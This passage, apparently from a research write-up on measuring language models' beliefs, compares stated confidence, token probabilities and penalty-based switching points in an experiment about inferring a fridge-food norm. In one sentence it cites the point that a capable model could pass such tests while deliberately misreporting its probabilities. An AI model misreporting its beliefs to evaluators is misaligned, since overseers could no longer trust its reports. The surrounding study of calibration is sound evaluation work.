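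Actions at the fridge also depend on what a violation costs. A model that leaves the yoghurt alone may think the ownership norm unlikely but the penalty severe. Suppose taking the food is worth one point, and a "violation" verdict costs $c$ points. A learner that maximises its expected score takes the food when

$$P(\text{violation})\times c < 1$$

When the choice is whether to take unlabelled food after asking, a learner with the reference posterior would stop taking it once the penalty exceeded 2.1 points after case 2, or 5.6 points after case 3. A model that acted as if its best guess were certain would stop at 10 points whenever that guess was the consent norm, because only label noise could then produce a violation. So if a model names the consent norm in every sample but gives it a stated probability of 88%, the penalty at which it stops after case 3 would show whether its samples or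 its stated probability better predicts its choices.

The experimenter should compare switching points across cases instead of relying on one, because models don't always apply stated costs or thresholds literally. When the experimenters in the abstention study told GPT-4o to abstain if its confidence was below a threshold, a threshold of only about 46% made it as likely to abstain as to answer at 80% confidence. If a model treated every penalty as twice its stated size, both switching points would halve, but the second would still be 2.7 times the first.

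### What agreement between readouts can prove

Single-letter samples at temperature 1 are draws from the token probabilities, so some agreement between sample frequencies and token probabilities is automatic. Confidence the model states in a separate conversation is a more independent check.

Even independent requests can share a bias. In the MMLU-Pro results, every model's stated confidence was at least 60 points above its accuracy but at most about 60 points above its token probability. Token probability must therefore have been at or above accuracy, so both readouts were too high or, at best, token probability was about right. Kim and Kang found a similar bias in both readouts, towards the model's own answers. Within a prompt, the answer the model produced there had a token probability 0.19 higher than the same model's answer from another prompt. Models also stated 0.04 more confidence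 in their own wrong answers than in another model's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction tuning worsens calibration and that the chat format worsens it slightly further. Both readouts could be too high for whichever fridge norm the model proposed first.

A strong prior for one norm would also pull every readout away from the reference posterior. Running the invented version with stones would reveal this better than adding another readout.

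Agreement between the methods would show that one set of weights summarises the model's outputs in the formats tested, so the experimenter could use whichever readout is easiest to run. The weights could still be wrong, they might not have come from Bayes' rule, and the model might not store them. Yamin and colleagues similarly note that a model that passes their tests is indistinguishable, on the cases tested, from an agent that really holds the stated probabilities, but that this is "closer to failing to falsify the belief report" than to proving it. They add that a sufficiently capable model could pass while deliberately misreporting.

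Agreement between the readouts is more convincing if they still agree after a change that should shift the weights on the candidate norms. If all three fall from about 0.88 to 0.47 after the contradictory case, a constant bias towards the consent norm can't explain the fall. A rule of thumb that cancels opposite verdicts could still explain it, so the experimenter also needs sequences with the same verdicts but different actions, and choices that weren't used to fit any of the readouts.
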